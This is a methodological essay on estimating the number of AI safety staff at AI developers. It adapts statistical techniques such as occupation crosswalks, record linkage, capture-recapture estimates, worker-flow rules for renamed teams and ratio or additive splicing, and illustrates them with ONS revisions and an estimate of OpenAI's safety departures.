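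Successive reorganizations make conversion harder. In *Crosswalks of occupation with CPS 1990-2020 sample*, a question on a forum for the statistics program Stata, a researcher with 30 years of data asks whether to convert from 1990 to 2000 codes and then from 2000 to 2010. Chaining crosswalks like this means multiplying their shares. If 50% of team A belongs in team B, and 40% of team B belongs in team C, the result is that 20% of A belongs in C. This is correct only if the people from A are typical of B. If they are B's only alignment researchers and C is the new alignment team, the correct share is 50%. It's safer to code the original team's members directly into the latest categories.

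### How Britain misapplied its new classification

Even with a good crosswalk, coders may put people in the wrong category. In July 2022 ONS announced that its surveys had been assigning some people to the wrong occupations since the switch to SOC 2020 in January 2021. ONS's *The impact of miscoding of occupational data in Office for National Statistics* (2022) found that this happened because the surveys mishandled extra details that sometimes determine a job's code. For example, the coding index has two entries for "accountant, financial, coal mine", one with the added word "qualified", and they lead to different occupations.

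Of the 412 detailed occupations, ONS rated 209 as potentially highly affected, meaning the error could have affected more than half of their cases. It rated another 90 as moderately affected. Most people in these occupations probably still had the right code, because the extra detail didn't matter for them. Correcting the highly affected occupations would have barely changed the nine major groups, with associate professionals falling by 0.2% and professionals rising by 0.3%.

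ONS measured that effect using survey respondents interviewed in successive quarters, comparing their old codes at the end of 2020 with their new ones at the start of 2021. It kept only people who had been in the same job for at least a year and excluded moves between categories that the new classification was meant to produce. The remaining moves were probably errors. Helme (2023), in *LFS & APS User Update*, lists further checks, including a comparison of survey answers with linked census answers.

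The correction took about a year. ONS had hoped to publish revised data in spring 2023, but postponed the release twice, finally to 11 July. By then, other researchers had used the faulty codes. NFER's *Revised employment and skills projections for The Skills Imperative 2035* explains that the errors had affected the starting year of its employment projections.

The same thing could easily happen with safety staff. A rule might put a "research engineer" in one category if the job advert mentions dangerous capabilities and in another if it doesn't. A coder who ignores the advert and goes by the title alone could get the total number of safety staff right but the split between alignment and evaluations badly wrong, so a plausible total is weak evidence that the detailed categories are correct. Compilers can run ONS's check on a small scale by listing everyone whose job stayed the same but whose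 category changed, and seeing whether the crosswalk explains each change.

### A crosswalk for safety teams

For an AI developer, the rows of the crosswalk are the old teams and the columns are the core, extended and broad tiers of safety work. Each column should contain only what its tier adds to the narrower ones, because otherwise an alignment researcher would be counted three times. The table also needs columns for dual-purpose work and non-safety work, so that every row adds up to 100%.

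Here is an invented company with 100 people in three teams:

| Old team | Staff | Core | Added by extended | Added by broad | Dual-purpose | Not safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 20 | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trust and Safety | 50 | 0% | 20% | 70% | 0% | 10% |
| Model Training | 30 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| **Converted staff** | **100** | **18** | **15** | **35** | **9** | **23** |

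The core tier has 18 people, the extended tier 33 and the broad tier 68, with nine more in dual-purpose work. A name-based count, which adds Alignment to Trust and Safety, would give 70. This is close to the broad total only because the count includes five people in Trust and Safety who don't do safety work and omits three evaluators in Model Training, and these errors nearly cancel.

Once a team has a row of shares, renaming the team doesn't change them. A merged team's row is the sum of the original teams' rows. If the company splits or closes a team, the old row still describes what its members did until that day.

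The conversion shares have to come from the work people did before the reorganization. News reports and online profiles make it easier to find where people went afterwards, but a person's new job may involve different work. Suppose a team of ten did only safety research, and after it closed, eight members continued that research while two moved to product work. The number of people doing safety research fell from ten to eight. A compiler who used 80% as the conversion share would convert the old ten to eight, compare that with the new eight, and wrongly report no change. Official statisticians avoid this error by applying both the old and new codes to the same answer about the same job.

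A compiler can list the team's known members and classify each from job adverts, papers and profiles dated shortly before the change. The compiler then puts each person in the category of their main work for a headcount, or splits their working time among the categories for a full-time-equivalent (FTE) series.

The old lists may also contain mistakes. In the census project, clerks recoded the 1970 answers, and the team kept each original code next to the corrected one. The original codes matter because the records to be converted still contain the original coders' errors. Likewise, if an old headcount wrongly included three office managers in a safety team, the sample used to calculate the shares should include those three, labeled "not safety". Leaving them out would carry the mistake into the new series.

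It also helps to store the evidence so that it can be reclassified if definitions change again. ONS describes a method called index coding, which gives every job title a permanent code and uses a separate look-up table to connect that code to the current classification. When the classification changes, the statistician replaces the table and reprocesses the old records. The method will soon be useful to ONS, which plans to start its next revision this autumn and has had requests from users for better coverage of emerging jobs in fields such as AI and cybersecurity (ONS, 2026). A compiler of safety headcounts could give every distinct job description a permanent number. If the extended tier later includes security staff, the compiler would only have to change the look-up table.

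### Weights that rest on ten or twenty people

An outsider often knows what only a few members of a team do. If those few are a random sample of *n* people from a team of *N*, and the true share in a category is *p*, the standard error of the converted count is:

***N* × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ]**

The last fraction accounts for the people in the sample, whose categories are already known. It falls to zero when the compiler has classified the whole team. The table applies the formula to a team of 100 in which 70 people do core research. The ranges are for samples with the same 70% share and use the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than adding and subtracting two standard errors.

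| People classified | Standard error of the count | 95% range for core staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 14 | 41–89 |
| 20 | 9 | 50–84 |
| 50 | 5 | 60–78 |
| 100 | 0 | 70 |

Ten people are enough to show that the team does a substantial amount of core research, but little else. Even with 20, a compiler couldn't tell whether a team with 60 core researchers a year later had grown or shrunk.

A sample in which everyone does the same work is especially misleading, because the formula gives an error of zero when the share is 100%. If ten out of ten people sampled from a large team do core research, the true share could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20, it could be as low as 86%. In the British survey, all 461 male IT directors went to one new occupation, but even there the true share could be slightly below 100%.

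Classifying every member of a team removes sampling error only for that team on that date. Suppose a team had ten members in 2026, seven of them in core research, and a compiler applies that 70% to the ten people who were on the team in 2024. If the two groups had no members in common but were hired for the same mix of work, the converted count would be seven with a standard error of about two, so the true number could plausibly be from three to ten. If most of the same people were on the team in both years and their jobs hadn't changed, the error would be much smaller.

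Errors in a fixed weight affect some comparisons more than others. If a team grew from 50 to 100 people before a reorganization, its estimated core staff doubles whatever constant share is used. Sampling error in the share therefore doesn't affect the growth rate within the old period, though drift in the true share can. Errors in the weight do affect comparisons between converted and new counts, and totals across teams whose weights are wrong by different amounts.

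These calculations also assume a random sample, which outsiders almost never have. People who publish papers and write detailed profiles are easier to classify than engineers who do neither. If a team has 20 researchers, all in core research, and 30 engineers, 15 of them in core research, the true core share is 35 out of 50, or 70%. A compiler who finds only the researchers will estimate 100%, whether they find ten or all 20. Identifying five engineers from old job adverts or conference talks would improve the estimate more than finding ten more researchers. If the compiler can't find any engineers, they know only that the core count is between 20 and 50.

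## Following individual staff through a reorganization

To estimate conversion shares, a compiler has to know who was on a team and what they did. The compiler can find out through follow-the-person tracing, which involves listing a team's members shortly before a reorganization and checking afterwards who stayed together, who moved elsewhere in the company and who left. The names come from public records, all of them incomplete. The rules for interpreting the moves come from labour economics, where researchers look for groups of workers who change employer together, because a move like this often means that a company has only changed its registration number.

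### Where the names come from

| Record | Who appears | Delay | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional profiles | Most technical staff, fewer people in other jobs | Often long, especially after a layoff | The title hides the team, or the person rewrites an old job years later |
| Team pages and archived copies | Whoever the company chooses to show, often researchers | Until someone edits the page and an archive saves it | People who have left stay on the page |
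| Author and contributor lists | People who publish or whom the company credits | Months between the work and its release | Outside co-authors look like staff, and engineers are missing |
| Departure notices | Senior and well-known staff | Usually days | Quiet exits and internal moves leave no notice |

Profiles on LinkedIn and similar sites are the broadest of these records. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses profile data from Revelio Labs, which compiles them. Coverage is especially good for information technology and for professional and scientific workers in North America and Europe, which makes the data well suited to studying AI developers. But coverage has grown over time, which can create a false trend. If the share of a 50-person team with profiles rises from 80% to 90%, the count rises from 40 to 45 even though the team is the same size.

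Data vendors try to correct for missing people and late updates. Revelio Labs' *Methodologies* gives an example in which an American engineer has a 90% chance of having a profile, so each engineer in the data counts as 1.1 people. Revelio corrects for late updates by comparing old snapshots with later ones and predicting which moves have yet to appear. These corrections rely on averages for an occupation, a country or a whole company, and a safety team may not resemble the average. Someone tracing a single team can wait six months and look up the same date again.

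Waiting for staff to update their profiles won't fix every error, because people also edit the entries for jobs they have already left. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared monthly versions of American LinkedIn profiles from 2020 to 2026 and found that 19.2% of users had edited the title or description of a past job. In technology and information the figure was nearly one in three, and the median edit came more than four years after the person had left the job. Using 2026 profiles to measure how common AI-related words were in job descriptions before ChatGPT gave a figure about 30% too high.

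Someone who moderated content in 2022 might now describe that job as AI safety, so current profiles could make the 2022 safety team look too large. People also edit their profiles most around the time they change employers, so profiles are probably least reliable for members who leave after a reorganization. The solution is to use copies of profiles saved at the time. Two copies can also give an approximate date for an edit, and Bloom and colleagues use the midpoint between the copies' dates. However, the person may have changed jobs months before editing the profile.

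Job titles are less useful for tracking staff at AI developers than at most companies. Dunham (2026), in *AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, reports that AI labs are replacing specific titles with "member of technical staff". A former OpenAI employee writes in the blog post *Whither Titlelage?* that everyone there had this title. An alignment researcher who starts making the chatbot faster therefore keeps the same title. Revelio infers occupations from skills, job descriptions, earlier titles and personal connections, which helps to tell an engineer from a lawyer. But the researcher's skills, history and connections are the same after the move, so a method like this will tend to keep classifying them as an alignment researcher.

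Author lists are better evidence of what people do, but they come late. A paper released in September may describe work finished in spring by a team that the company closed in June. System cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks, can credit engineers and testers who never write papers, though some of the people listed may have helped for only a week. A change in publishing policy can also remove people from these lists. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who estimated its safety departures in 2024, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If that is right, some researchers may have dropped off author lists without changing their work.

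### Linking the records

Record linkage means deciding which entries on different lists refer to the same person. If a team page lists Kate Lindqvist and a later paper lists the same person as Katherine Lindqvist, a compiler who fails to link the two entries will record a departure and a hire that never happened.

Small error rates can distort counts considerably. *Adjusting Imperfect Data* (Vilhuber, 2009) describes a project that corrected wrong personal identification numbers in one American state's wage records. The corrections affected just over 0.5% of records, but before they were made, the count of people starting jobs was 2% too high and the count of people returning to a former employer was nearly 6% too high.

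Names rarely settle a match on their own, so statisticians calculate the odds:

**odds of a match = prior odds × (how often a field agrees for the same person ÷ how often it agrees for different people), multiplied over all fields**

Suppose a team page has 40 names, a set of papers has 50, and about 25 people are on both. About 25 of the 2,000 possible pairs are then true matches, so the prior odds are 1 to 79. If surnames agree in 98% of true pairs and 1% of false ones, a shared surname multiplies the odds by 98. If first initials agree in 95% of true pairs and 8% of false ones, a shared initial multiplies them by about 12, which brings the odds to roughly 15 to 1, or a 94% chance of a match. For a common surname that agrees in 5% of false pairs, the chance drops to about 75%, and the compiler should look for other evidence, such as the person's university. Multiplying the ratios assumes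 that the fields are independent.

Statistical agencies automate this because they have millions of records. A safety team is small enough to check every doubtful pair by hand.

Gaps in a person's history also need a rule. France's national statistics office found people in employment records who worked for the same employer in, for example, 1978 and 1980 but had no record for 1979. It assumed that a typing error was more likely than a year away, so it created the missing records, which added about 1.2% to the dataset. Similarly, if someone appears on a team page in January 2024 and January 2026 but not in 2025, it is sensible to count them as on the team in 2025 unless evidence shows they spent the year on another team.

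### Estimating how many people the records miss

Two incomplete lists can show roughly how many people are on neither. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They tag a catch, release it, and see what share of a second catch has tags. With *n*₁ people on the first list, *n*₂ on the second and *m* on both, the estimated total is:

***N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m***

Suppose an archived team page lists 24 people, papers name 30, and 18 people are on both. The page therefore includes 60% of the 30 authors. If it also includes 60% of the whole team, the team has 24 / 0.6 = 40 members. The two lists together contain 36 different people, so about four are missing from both. The standard error of the estimate of 40 is nearly three people, so the team's true size could easily be anywhere from 36 to 45.

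The estimate depends on the lists being independent, which means that being on one list doesn't make a person more or less likely to be on the other. This is often false for AI developers, because well-known researchers appear everywhere and engineers hardly anywhere. Take a team of 50 researchers and 50 engineers, and two lists that each include 80% of the researchers and 20% of the engineers:

| Group | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimate | True number |
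| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 | 50 |
| Engineers | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| Everyone together | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 | 100 |

Estimating everyone as one group misses 26 people. Estimating each group separately gives the correct total here, but the estimate for engineers depends on only two who appear on both lists. If a third had appeared on both, that estimate would have fallen from 50 to 33.

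Linkage errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. In the example with 40 people, missing three of the 18 matches would cut *m* to 15 and raise the estimate to 48. Outside co-authors also inflate it, since they are on the paper but could never be on the team page. The lists need to cover the same date, because someone who left in March can't appear on a list made in June.

A compiler should therefore remove outsiders, check the links and estimate groups separately where they are large enough. Any remaining dependence between the lists usually makes the estimate too low.

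### Publishing totals and keeping names private

A file that tracks named people between teams can harm them even if every entry is public. An employer could use it to guess who had talked to a journalist, and a stranger could use it to harass people whose work they dislike. In the European Union, data-protection law also covers information that people have made public themselves. Whoever compiles the headcount needs names to link the records but can publish only the totals, which are all that readers need.

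LinkedIn similarly withholds audience figures from advertisers for groups of fewer than 300 people. *Gender Gaps in Online Social Connectivity, Promotion and Relocation Reports on LinkedIn* (2023) lost 36 of its 192 combinations of user characteristics because of this limit. A threshold of 300 would hide nearly every safety team, so a headcount needs a lower one. Five is a reasonable minimum for any published group, with smaller groups combined. The compiler also has to make sure that nobody can work out a hidden number by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 40 for three teams and shows two of them at 22 and 15, readers can work out that the third has three members.

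The working file should hold only what the count requires, such as employer, team, dates and type of work, and no guesses about why someone left. It is safer to replace names with random numbers and keep the key in a separate file, which the compiler can delete after checking the series. The event record can still name team leaders whose moves a company has announced, because they hold public roles.

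### Groups of workers who move together

Economists face a problem similar to tracking a safety team after it is renamed. A company's identification number can change when it gets a new owner or legal form, so in the data the old company appears to close and a new one appears to open with the same staff. Vilhuber cites an estimate that in Pennsylvania's records from the 1980s, such false job changes would have been the main source of moves between employers in the same industry.

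If nearly everyone leaves company A at the same time and turns up at company B, then A and B are probably the same company. The U.S. Census Bureau applies this idea to quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance:

1. For each worker, find separations and hires. A separation is a quarter with pay from an employer, followed by a quarter without it. A hire is the reverse.
2. Pair each separation with the same person's hires in that quarter or the next.
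3. Count how many people moved between each pair of employers, and drop any pair with fewer than six.
4. Calculate what share of the old employer's staff moved to the new one, and what share of the new employer's staff came from the old one. A share of 80% counts as large.
5. Check whether the old employer stopped paying anyone after the move, and whether the new one had paid nobody before it.
6. Add any links that employers reported themselves.

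The Bureau treats the new employer as a successor if the pair meets at least one of four conditions:

| Condition | Typical case |
| --- | --- |
| At least 80% of the old employer's staff moved, and the old employer disappeared | A company closes and its staff join a larger one |
| At least 80% of the new employer's staff came from the old one, and the new employer has just appeared | Part of a company becomes a separate one |
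| Both shares are at least 80% | The same company has a new number |
| Six or more people moved, and an employer reported the link | A partial transfer that the company itself confirms |

The thresholds go back to *Successor/Predecessor Firms* (McKinney 2002), a pilot study of Florida employers between 1993 and 1998. McKinney used the 80% share and a minimum of five workers, then varied both. In one quarter of 1998, 1,108 employers closed and had at least 80% of their workers move to a single destination. The count would have been 1,317 with a 60% threshold and 835 with a 90% threshold. McKinney considered the results resilient to the choice of threshold, at least below 90%.

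The minimum number of workers mattered far more. The largest category was employers that stayed open while a smaller share of their workers moved to the same place. Raising the minimum from five to ten cut this category from 13,464 to 5,077, and a minimum of 25 left only 1,375. Small groups are very common, and it is hard to tell which are meaningful.

*Using Worker Flows in the Analysis of the Firm* (Benedetto, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2003) extended the method from finding renamed companies to distinguishing kinds of change, including mergers and outsourcing. According to Vilhuber's summary, the 2007 journal version covered 18 states and rated each link by whether the old employer closed within two quarters and whether at least 80% of its staff moved together, with matching tests for the new employer. A pair with both shares above 80% counted as a change of employer number. Such pairs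 made up about 12% of the events that met at least one test, and 1–2% of all hires in the data.

Two percentages help to tell whether a safety team was merged or renamed. One is the share of the old team's staff who joined the new team, and the other is the share of the new team's staff who came from the old one. If all 20 members of a team move into a division, bringing it to 100 people, the shares are 100% and 20%, which suggests a merger. If the same 20 people make up an entire new team, both shares are 100%, which suggests a renaming.

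People can also move together without any relabelling. *All at One Company*, a newsletter article, describes how a group who had left OpenAI together founded Anthropic in 2021. If at least six of them moved within two quarters and made up 80% of the new company's first staff, the Census rules would count Anthropic as a successor of OpenAI. The safety researchers among them are departures in a headcount of OpenAI alone, but transfers in a headcount of both companies.

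### How well the rules work

The first check is to compare the rules with what companies report. Florida employers had reported 16,891 successor relationships, and McKinney found worker flows that confirmed 42% of them. Among those confirmed, the flows and the reports agreed on which company was the successor in only 65% of cases, so both methods gave the same answer for about 28% of reported relationships. The flows also suggested another 51,004 relationships that nobody had reported. These results don't show which source was wrong, but they are a good reason to use both.

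In *Does the Use of Worker Flows Improve the Analysis of Establishment Turnover?*, Hethey-Maier and Schmieder (2013) used German social security records from 1975 to 2004 to study cases where the identification number of a workplace with more than three employees appeared or disappeared. Only about 35–40% of these cases were likely to be real openings or closures.

This doesn't mean that the other 60% or more had only changed their numbers. Using their totals, the new numbers with more than three employees divide as follows:

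| Largest group of workers from a single old workplace | Interpretation | Share of new numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30% of the new staff | Real opening | 37% |
| 30–80% of the new staff | Probably an opening, but uncertain | 36% |
| Over 80% of the new staff, but less than 80% of the old | Spin-off or break-up | 16% |
| Over 80% of both, and the old workplace disappeared | Change of number | 5% |
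| Other combinations | Unclear | 6% |

Clear cases of relabelling are fairly rare, and the uncertain cases in the middle are the hardest to classify. Anyone compiling safety headcounts should expect this and include an "uncertain" category.

Hethey-Maier and Schmieder then tested in three ways whether their categories matched real events. First, they compared the year a number first appeared with the founding year the workplace gave in a survey. Among workplaces that described themselves as new establishments, the correlation was 0.88 for those the method classed as clear openings, excluding the smallest, and −0.08 for those it classed as changes of number. Second, they compared the categories with the business cycle. Closures that scattered their workers rose with unemployment (a correlation of 0.68), while changes of number showed no significant link. Third, they followed workers' pay and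 found lasting losses among people from scattered workplaces, but not among those whose workplace had only changed its number. The agreement between three independent tests is convincing, although they don't show whether any individual case was classed correctly.

*How sensitive is the analysis of firm and employment dynamics* (Geurts, 2015) compares linking Belgian companies by worker flows with a traditional method that uses official records, names and addresses. Without correction, the number of jobs created by new companies was more than 80% too high. The traditional method reduced the error to 50%, and worker flows reduced it to less than 10%. However, the worker-flow method couldn't detect false openings among companies with one to four employees, because it requires a group of at least five.

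*The Impact of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Benefits on Workers* (Hyman 2022) provides the most direct check for mistakes, comparing the Census links with records of known mass layoffs and bankruptcies. The 80% rule did relatively well but failed in two situations that also matter for AI developers. After a bankruptcy, the group that carries on together elsewhere may be less than 80% of the old staff because so many people are out of work. A safety team that loses half its members to resignations would fail the test for the same reason. The rule also failed for leased workers, because when they went back to the agency that employed them, it could look as if the agency had taken over the company. Contractors on a red-teaming project could cause the same error, which is another reason to keep them separate from employees.

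It is also hard to tell from worker flows why people moved. Flaaen, Shapiro and Sorkin (2013) matched American employment records with a survey of workers. Over 40% of the job losses that the records classed as displacements were not displacements by the workers' own accounts. The records also missed about 70% of the displacements that workers reported. A compiler who sees ten people leave a team after a reorganization can't conclude that the company pushed them out.

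### Rules for teams of five to fifty

Economists have never agreed on a single threshold. Vilhuber lists 50% for Denmark, 75% for Finland, 80% for the United States and about 100 workers for Italy, and Geurts uses 50% to identify a renamed company. In a small team, one person can decide the result, which matters more than the exact threshold. The table shows how often the 80% rule would miss a team that had only changed its name, if each member independently had a 10% chance of leaving the company at about the same time.

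| Team size | Weight of one person | People needed for 80% | Chance of missing a renaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 percentage points | 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 10 points | 8 | 7% |
| 20 | 5 points | 16 | 4% |
| 50 | 2 points | 40 | 1% |

A contentious reorganization may drive out more people. If each member has a 20% chance of leaving, the rule fails to identify nearly a third of renamed teams of ten, and a higher proportion of larger teams. It therefore makes sense to count people who have left the company as departures and exclude them before calculating the share.

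The minimum group size needs adjusting too. The Census minimum of six excludes any team of five, and Geurts writes that most methods start from three to five. Three is too few inside a single company, because staff have a limited number of places to go. Suppose a company closes a team of ten and sends each member to one of ten other teams at random. There is a 60% chance that at least three of them end up on the same team, but less than a 2% chance that at least five do. Managers actually place people with similar skills together, so such groupings are probably even more common.

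An adapted procedure for safety teams could look like this:

1. List the members of the old team and of every possible successor within about three months of the change.
2. Set aside those who left the company.
3. Find the successor that received the most people from the old team.
4. Calculate that group as a share of the old members who stayed at the company, and as a share of the successor's staff.
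5. If both shares are at least 80%, treat the change as a renaming. If only the old team's share is, treat it as a merger. If only the successor's share is, treat it as a split. Otherwise, treat it as a dispersal.
6. Repeat the calculation with one person more and one person fewer in the group. If the answer changes, mark the case as uncertain.
7. For groups of fewer than five, accept a link only if a memo, job advert or news report supports it.

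Suppose two members of a ten-person team resign and seven of the other eight join a new team of nine. Those seven are 88% of the staff who stayed but 78% of the new team, so the procedure suggests a merger. If the eighth person had joined in place of an outsider, the second share would have been 89% and the result a renaming. Because one person's move would change the result, the compiler should mark the case uncertain until they find a document. The original rule would have divided by all ten members, making the first share only 70%.

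People the compiler can't find also make the shares uncertain. If 12 of 20 former members are traceable and ten of them moved together, the true share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Dropping the missing eight would give 83% and make the case look clearer than it is.

Sometimes it is better to leave a figure out. A Finnish employers' organization changed its company codes between 1989 and 1990, and researchers used worker flows to match the old codes with the new ones. About two-thirds of the companies had one clear predecessor, but the rest included too many possible mergers and splits. Vilhuber reports that the researchers decided not to publish how many people left their employers that year.

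### When people stay but the work changes

The main weakness of worker flows is that they track people, while a safety headcount is meant to measure work. Hethey-Maier and Schmieder define a continuing workplace as one where a large part of the staff had been together the year before. That is reasonable for studying layoffs, where the question is whether people kept their jobs. But if 18 members of a 20-person safety team move together to a new team that improves the chatbot's writing style, the change will count as a renaming under these rules. An activity-based count should record that 18 people have stopped doing safety work.

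Tracing staff through a reorganization means finding out where each person went and what they do there. Profiles usually show whether someone still works at the company, but evidence of their current work has to come from job adverts for the new team, contributor lists that describe people's roles, or papers on projects that began after the move. A paper on an older project is weak evidence, because authors often finish papers after changing teams.

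A traced group, or cohort, also leaves out everyone who joins later. Suppose a compiler follows 20 safety staff for a year:

| Result after a year | People |
| --- | --- |
| Still doing safety work | 11 |
| At the company, doing other work | 4 |
| Left the company | 3 |
| Not found | 2 |

The cohort now includes 11 to 13 people in safety work, 35–45% fewer than before. But if the company has also hired or transferred nine others into safety, the total number of people in safety work is 20 to 22. A cohort can only shrink, except when people return, so annual reports of its size would show a decline at any company.

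The compiler can find the new people by also tracing backwards, which means listing the current safety staff and finding out where each of them was a year ago. A headcount needs both methods, because tracing backwards misses everyone who has left and tracing forwards misses everyone who has arrived. Starting a new cohort each year also helps, because otherwise the group being followed will include fewer and fewer of the people who do the work.

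### What Kokotajlo's estimate shows

Kokotajlo's estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 is a cohort count, meaning it starts with a group of people and counts how many were still at the company in August 2024. He knew the group, so his estimate is useful evidence for the departures term of the accounting identity. But with numbers this small, approximate figures leave the share who had left quite uncertain. If 30 could mean 27 to 33 and 16 could mean 14 to 18, that share was between a third and 58%.

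Outsiders can only partly check the figure. Goldman's article names eight people who had left, besides the two heads of the Superalignment team, and Kokotajlo brings the total to eleven. Even if all eleven were in the original group, three of the 14 departures would be unidentified. Kokotajlo had left in April, four months before giving the estimate, so he could no longer see directly who was still there. OpenAI's reply, as Goldman quotes it, defended the company's safety record but gave no number.

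The rules for worker flows wouldn't have detected most of this change. Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up" over several months, with no coordinated move. Departures like these are real losses that renaming can't explain. But the estimate doesn't show how unusual they were, and to find out, a compiler would have to trace a similar group elsewhere in OpenAI's research staff over the same months.

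The estimate also doesn't show how many people worked on AGI safety at OpenAI that August. The total was 16 only if nobody had joined and everyone who remained was doing the same work. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed after the Superalignment team closed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, which leaves the number unclear. OpenAI was also advertising for alignment researchers by mid-September. If it had already hired or transferred 14 people into this work by August, the total would still have been 30.

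The estimate excludes other safety staff. Goldman notes that OpenAI had people working on the safety of its existing models, many of whom would fall in the extended or broad tier of a safety headcount. Dividing 16 by OpenAI's total staff would give a safety share that leaves out these people and any recruits.

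## Joining the segments and revising earlier years

After dating a break and converting the old categories, a compiler may still have a series in two pieces, such as a count by team name up to 2024 and a count by activity from 2025. The compiler can leave a marked gap between them, splice them with an adjustment estimated at a date that both methods cover, or back-cast the earlier years under the current method.

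| Choice | What it needs | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked gap | The date of the break | Nothing |
| Splice | At least one date measured both ways | The old method's error behaved in earlier years as it did at the overlap |
| Back-cast from records | Records of individuals for every earlier year | Early records are as complete as recent ones |

Back-casting is the best choice when the records exist. With archived team pages, papers and saved profiles from 2023, a compiler can classify the staff of 2023 by today's definition. But older records are usually less complete, so a team that stayed the same size can seem to have grown. Without any records, a back-cast is only a guess about growth, like McAleese's rule that every organization had always been its current size.

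### Ratio and additive links

Splicing usually takes one of two forms. Both start from an overlap, a date for which the compiler has an old and a new figure.

**Ratio link: adjusted value = earlier value × (new ÷ old at the overlap)**

**Additive link: adjusted value = earlier value + (new − old at the overlap)**

The ratio link assumes that the old method always captured the same proportion of the people it should have counted. The additive link assumes that it always missed the same number. Suppose an old method found 80 safety staff in 2025 and a new one found 120:

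| Year | Old count | Ratio link (× 1.5) | Additive link (+ 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 2024 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| 2025 | 80 | 120 | 120 |

Safety staff doubled over the two years according to the ratio link, but grew by only half according to the additive one. The ratio link is right if the old method missed engineers, who make up a third of every team, and the additive link is right if the old method missed one evaluations team that has had 40 members all along. If the company set up that evaluations team in 2025, both links are wrong, because the old counts for 2023 and 2024 were correct and the number of safety staff tripled. The compiler can't tell from the formulas which case applies, and has to find out who the missing 40 people were and when they started.

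When the error grew gradually, the compiler can phase the correction in:

**adjusted value = earlier value + *w* × (new − old at the overlap)**

Here *w* rises from 0, at a date when the old method was still accurate, to 1 at the overlap. The starting date needs evidence, which an event record can often supply.

Both links can give wrong results when earlier counts are small. A ratio link leaves zero at zero, so a company that had no named safety team in 2021 will show no safety staff that year, even if a dozen people were doing safety work. An additive link can produce negative counts when the new figure is lower than the old one. For example, a correction of −30 turns an earlier count of 20 into −10.

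Whether to use a link of this kind also depends on which side of the break contains the error. Such links suit a change of definition or source, where the old method was flawed all along. A reorganization, however, can make a previously accurate count wrong from a known date. Suppose a name-based count was correctly 60 until a company dissolved one of its safety teams in May, then fell to 35 because 25 people carried on the same work in product teams. The following January, an activity-based count finds all 60. The ratio at the overlap is 60/35, or about 1.7. Applying it to the earlier years would turn the correct 60 into 103, when only the counts after May need correcting.

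Sometimes the old and new counts do not overlap. The last old count might be 80 in January 2025 and the first new one 120 in January 2026. Linking them directly assumes that the actual headcount did not change in between. If the company hired 20 safety staff that year, the change of method accounts for only 20 of the 40 extra people. An additive link would then raise every earlier year by 40 instead of 20 and hide the hires.

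### How Britain's R&D survey lost track of small firms

Most of these difficulties arose in British statistics on business R&D within four years. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses an annual survey, BERD, to estimate how much businesses spend on R&D. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, separately publishes the spending for which companies claim R&D tax credits. ONS (2022) reported that the survey's estimate for 2020 was £26.9 billion and that the tax figure for the financial year 2020–21 was £11.2 billion higher. In most countries the survey gives the larger figure, because some businesses do R&D without claiming for it.

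The main cause was that ONS drew its sample from a list of businesses known to do R&D. A business usually got on the list by reporting R&D in another ONS survey. Those surveys covered every business with 250 or more employees but only a random sample of smaller ones, so a small firm could do research for years without a chance to join the list. This mattered little in the 1980s, when ONS designed the survey and large companies did most of the research. By 2021 the list represented about 40,000 businesses in Great Britain, compared with 84,600 UK companies in the tax statistics for 2020–21. A count of safety staff based on a list of well-known organizations can miss new ones in the same way.

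The definition of R&D had nothing to do with it. Both sources followed the OECD's *Frascati Manual*, and when ONS matched the records of individual businesses, those in both sources reported fairly similar amounts. Tens of thousands of businesses were in the tax records but absent from the survey's list. Correcting for them moved the series a long way:

| Year | Original estimate (£ billion) | Corrected estimate (£ billion) | Difference (£ billion) |
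| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 25.2 | 40.2 | 15.0 |
| 2019 | 26.0 | 41.6 | 15.6 |
| 2020 | 26.9 | 43.0 | 16.1 |

In the accounting identity, the whole difference is a change in coverage and reflects no extra research spending by any company.

### How ONS carried the correction back

ONS couldn't go back and survey the missing firms, so it estimated their spending in three steps:

1. For 68 combinations of product group and business size, it divided the estimated number of R&D businesses on the general business register by the estimated number on the survey's list.
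2. It multiplied the 2018 spending in each combination by that ratio, called an uplift factor.
3. It carried the corrected 2018 level forward to 2020 and back to 2014, using the growth rates it had already published.

The factors varied widely. For software development, the factor was 11.7 among businesses with fewer than 100 employees and 1.3 among larger ones. For pharmaceuticals, it was 1.1 for both.

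Multiplying by 11.7 is accurate only if missing firms spend as much on average as listed ones. For example, if the listed small software firms spent £100 million, the method would give a total of £1.17 billion, but the correct total would be £635 million if the missing firms spent half as much each. ONS tested the assumption by matching two years of survey data with tax records and found that average spending was about the same.

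It used the tax records only for checks of this kind. Raising the survey's estimate directly to match the tax data would have included mistaken and fraudulent claims, along with some research done overseas. It would also have left out businesses that don't claim, and about 30% of the businesses that did R&D in 2021 either had no plans to claim or were unsure. Online profiles could similarly be used to check whether a safety headcount based on a list of teams has missed people, but they are a poor source for the corrected total if some of those people exaggerate their safety work.

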